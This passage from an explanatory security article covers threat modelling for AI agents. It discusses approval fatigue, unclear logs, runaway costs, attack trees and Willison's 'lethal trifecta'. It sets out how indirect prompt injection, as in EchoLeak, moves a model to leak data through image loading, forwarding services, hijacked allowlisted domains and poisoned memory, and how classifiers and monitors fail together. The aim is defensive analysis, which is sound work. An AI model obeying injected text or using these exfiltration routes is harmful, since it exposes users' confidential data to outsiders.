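Anthropic sells the product that this experiment supports, and the testers were not working on their own projects, where they might have been more careful. These caveats cast less doubt on the decline over a session. That decline makes short tests misleading, because they show people only a few requests, when they are most attentive. Fully automated tests often involve no people.

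Schneider suggests increasing scrutiny when people approve more than 95 per cent of requests. Claude Code's users are always above that threshold, so the rule would add requests when they already get too many. Fewer requests, each covering a larger decision, may work better. Users reject 39 per cent of Claude's plans, although some of those rejections presumably concern the plan's quality rather than its safety.

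Anthropic also commissioned a test of indirect prompt injection, in which none of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. The latest models already had an average failure rate of only 0.09 per cent without auto mode, so there was almost no room for auto mode to improve the result. Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant approvals but wants more independent confirmation. One remaining concern is a malicious software package whose installation looks like a routine step in the project.

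### Unclear logs and runaway costs

If a log shows only which account sent an email, a reader can't tell whether the user or the agent decided to send it. Many diagrams include a log, and a reviewer may treat its existence as a sufficient answer to the question about repudiation. Penetration testers look for a harmful effect and rarely check afterwards who caused it. It would also be useful to give the logs to someone who did not watch the session and ask them which actions the user requested.

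Schneider compares the OWASP agentic list with AIUC-1, an audited security standard for AI agents. The standard's July 2026 release makes logging every tool call a core requirement, but logging how one agent delegated work to another is optional. A company could therefore pass an audit with logs that show what was done but not who initiated it.

Cost is also a property of the whole loop. In their position paper on monitoring, Zhang and colleagues list several ways cost can grow out of control, including endless loops, bursts of tool calls and unusually expensive tools. STRIDE's denial-of-service question should prompt a reviewer to consider these, but the total may keep growing even when every component stays within its own limit.

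The growth can be faster than it looks, because the model rereads its context at every step. If the context starts at *s* tokens and each step adds *g*, then over *n* steps the model reads:

Total tokens = *n* × *s* + *g* × *n* × (*n* − 1) / 2

If an agent's context starts at 10,000 tokens and grows by 1,000 per step, the model processes 390,000 input tokens over 20 steps and 5.95 million over 100. Five times as many steps therefore means about 15 times as much input, although discounts for repeated text may reduce the bill. A short test would not reveal this growth, but OpenClaw's default allowance of 48 hours per model attempt leaves plenty of time for it to occur.

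The simplest defence is to have ordinary code enforce a limit on total spending. According to Schneider, AIUC-1 requires limits for individual tools, but in July it did not require monitoring for abnormal spending. Neither that gap nor Zhang and colleagues' list shows how often agents overspend.

### Five zones and attack trees

Schneider's remedy is to analyse the path of an attack as well as the components. Schneider, in *Every Component Passed Review So How Did the Agent Exfiltrate Everything?*, a talk for the TROOPERS security conference in 2026, divides an agent system into five zones:

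1. Input surfaces, including emails, documents and tool descriptions
2. Planning and reasoning, where the model chooses the next step
3. Tool execution
4. Memory and state
5. Communication between agents

The zones show where an attack can enter and where it can move next. The reviewer still uses lists of threats such as OWASP's to label the findings. The reviewer assigns each component to a zone, lists every way for outside text to enter, and follows realistic attacks from zone to zone. The reviewer then turns the most serious paths into attack trees and uses them to choose controls. Finally, the reviewer asks what happens if each control fails and looks for parts of the system that the analysis left out.

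For EchoLeak, the goal at the top of the tree would be that confidential data reaches an outsider. Four conditions have to hold together:

- the outsider's text enters the context window
- confidential data is in the same context window
- the model follows the outsider's text
- something in the answer causes an outgoing request

Blocking any one of these stops the attack, so the team can choose the condition that it can block most reliably.

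A tree also helps estimate the combined effect of imperfect controls. Schneider's slides give the examples of a classifier that blocks about 85 per cent of injections and a guardrail on the agent's goals that blocks about 70 per cent. If the two fail independently, the share of attacks that gets past both is:

0.15 × 0.30 = 0.045

If the classifier and the guardrail fail independently, 4.5 per cent of attacks get past both. However, they may well fail on the same attacks, since both judge the same text. In the worst case, the guardrail misses everything that the classifier misses, and 15 per cent of attacks get through. Assuming independence can therefore make a system look more than three times as safe as it is.

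Schneider bases the method on his own reviews, which he sells. He cites a study in which practitioners understood attack trees and found them useful, but the study does not show that reviewers find more flaws when they use the five zones.

### A checklist for one path

In the earlier example of a small platform with a mail tool and a memory file, suppose a stranger's email says that the user wants copies of all invoices sent to a new address. The agent reads the email on Monday, and on Friday the user asks it to send an invoice to a client. The table shows how the stranger's sentence moves through the system.

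Schneider says in his slides that any question reviewers can't answer with "yes" marks a gap, but "yes" is the dangerous answer to some of his questions, such as whether unvalidated tool output can enter memory. In the reworded versions below, "yes" always means the control exists.

| Crossing | Question | Control on this platform |
|---|---|---|
| Input to planning | Does each piece of text reach the model with its source and trust level? | Label the email as coming from an outsider |
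| Planning to tools | Do the agent's permissions cover only the current task? | On Monday, let it read mail but not send any |
| Tools to memory | Does the platform check tool results before storing them? | Ask the user before saving a preference that came from an email |
| Memory to the next plan | Does every stored note keep its source? | On Friday, show the model that the note came from a stranger |
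| Agent to agent | Does each agent treat messages from other agents as untrusted input? | Not needed until someone adds a second agent |
| Whole path | Does ordinary code control every route out? | Hold mail to a new address until the user has confirmed the address |

The reviewer then assumes that each control fails. The labels work only if the model follows them, and a tired user may confirm a false preference. The Monday restriction does not help on Friday, when the agent needs to send mail. If these controls fail, the check on new addresses is the last defence. It should show the address prominently and appear rarely enough that the user reads it.

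Schneider recommends at least two independent controls for every high-priority step. Labels on the email and on the stored note aren't independent, because both depend on the same model's judgement.

### Separating three capabilities

Willison's simpler rule for preventing data theft is that no agent should combine three capabilities, which together he names the "lethal trifecta". Such an agent can read private data, takes in text that an outsider may have written, and can send information out of the system. He considers guardrails advertised as catching 95 per cent of attacks inadequate because attackers can keep trying. Removing one of the three capabilities prevents the theft even if the model follows every hostile instruction.

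Restricting the outgoing channel is usually the least burdensome defence. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which reached ordinary ChatGPT accounts in June 2026, uses fixed rules to limit outgoing requests. Hostile text can still cause wrong answers, but an attacker has fewer ways to extract private data.

The hard part is finding every outgoing channel. Reddy and Gujral note that Copilot could not send emails on its own, so a reviewer who looked only at its tools might have concluded there was no outgoing channel. But the chat window loaded images, which provided one. Willison reports a similar flaw in Microsoft's Copilot Cowork in May 2026. The agent could send messages to the user's own inbox without approval, and images in those messages could leak data when the user opened them.

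Lists of permitted destinations can also fail. The list for Salesforce's agent included an expired web domain, which researchers registered. Anthropic's Claude Cowork could contact Anthropic's file service, where an attacker with an account could receive a victim's files. In EchoLeak, a permitted Microsoft service forwarded requests elsewhere. A destination is therefore safe only if outsiders cannot take it over, receive data through it or make it forward data.

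In assessing defences, Reddy and Gujral also favour controlling outgoing data. They expect strict browser rules and restricted web addresses to stop the automatic leak, but do not expect labels on outside text to do so. They ran no experiments. They are also inconsistent about excluding outside email from internal questions, writing that this would have defeated EchoLeak by design but marking it in their table as failing at the last step. They expect human review to stop nearly every step, which is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's experiment.

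Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* (2026) proposes persistent memory as a fourth dangerous capability. Memory can defeat an attempt to separate the other three, though it does not give an attacker another way to send data out. If one session reads the web and another handles private files, a shared memory can carry hostile text from the first to the second. A reviewer who applies Willison's rule should therefore treat any memory that outside text can reach as untrusted content.

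The rule also covers only data theft, so an agent with no outgoing channel could still delete the user's files. Meta's similar "Rule of Two", which Snyk describes, replaces outside communication with the broader ability to change things, such as sending an email or altering a database. This covers more kinds of harm but is harder to follow, because most useful agents change something.

### Monitoring sequences of actions

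Many people want an agent with all three of Willison's capabilities, so some systems will need monitoring. Reading a build log and posting to a public page are both normal, but posting immediately after reading the log deserves attention. Schneider recommends comparing the whole sequence of actions with the user's original request.

For this purpose, Zhang and colleagues suggest recording, among other things, the source of each retrieved document, a fingerprint that reveals later changes, whether a tool returned instructions instead of data, and whether one agent's output became another's input. They also suggest flagging any document that keeps appearing in unrelated conversations. This might have helped detect EchoLeak, because Aim Labs wrote its test email so that Copilot would retrieve it for questions on many subjects.

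An alert after the event would have come too late to stop EchoLeak, because the data left as soon as the answer appeared. The monitor has to check the answer before the chat window displays it. It also has to infer what the user intended, which is hard for the same reasons that detecting prompt injection is. A fixed rule, such as one against posting build logs publicly, is more reliable but covers only combinations that someone has anticipated.

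### Whether careful STRIDE would be enough

A defender of STRIDE could blame these failures on hasty reviews, since an experienced reviewer who used STRIDE per interaction would surely ask what a stranger's email can do once it reaches the model. EchoLeak is a good test of this argument because the whole attack sequence is public.

The flow from the mailbox to the context window carries a risk of tampering, since a stranger supplies text that the model may follow. The flow from the model to the chat window carries a risk of information disclosure, so the reviewer should test the filter on links. The flow from the chat window to the permitted Microsoft service also carries a risk of information disclosure, because the service forwards requests. Examining these flows for these threats leads the reviewer to all three vulnerabilities that Ravia counts.

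The reply is therefore largely right about the six categories, and Schneider agrees that STRIDE would reveal the problem if the reviewer applied it to the attack path. But the reviewer has to include automatic image loading and the forwarding service in the diagram, which is much easier after reading about EchoLeak. STRIDE also doesn't require anyone to connect the three answers. Each might look minor on its own, because the link filter seems to protect against a manipulated model and the browser's rules seem to protect against a faulty filter.

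STRIDE per interaction would help more with some of the other weaknesses than with others. Considering repudiation should lead a reviewer to notice unclear logs, and considering denial of service should lead them to runaway cost. Memory poisoning is a form of tampering, but to find it the reviewer has to connect a write in one session with a read in another. None of the categories naturally leads the reviewer to ask whether people still read approval requests after receiving dozens of them.

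Neither Schneider nor the researchers who studied memory and approvals measured how often real reviews miss these weaknesses. The view that reviews tend to miss them is based on cases such as EchoLeak and on the judgement of practitioners, some of whom sell an alternative to those reviews. The experiments show that the weaknesses are real, but a team can only find out whether its own reviews miss them by checking its past threat models and test plans for each weakness.
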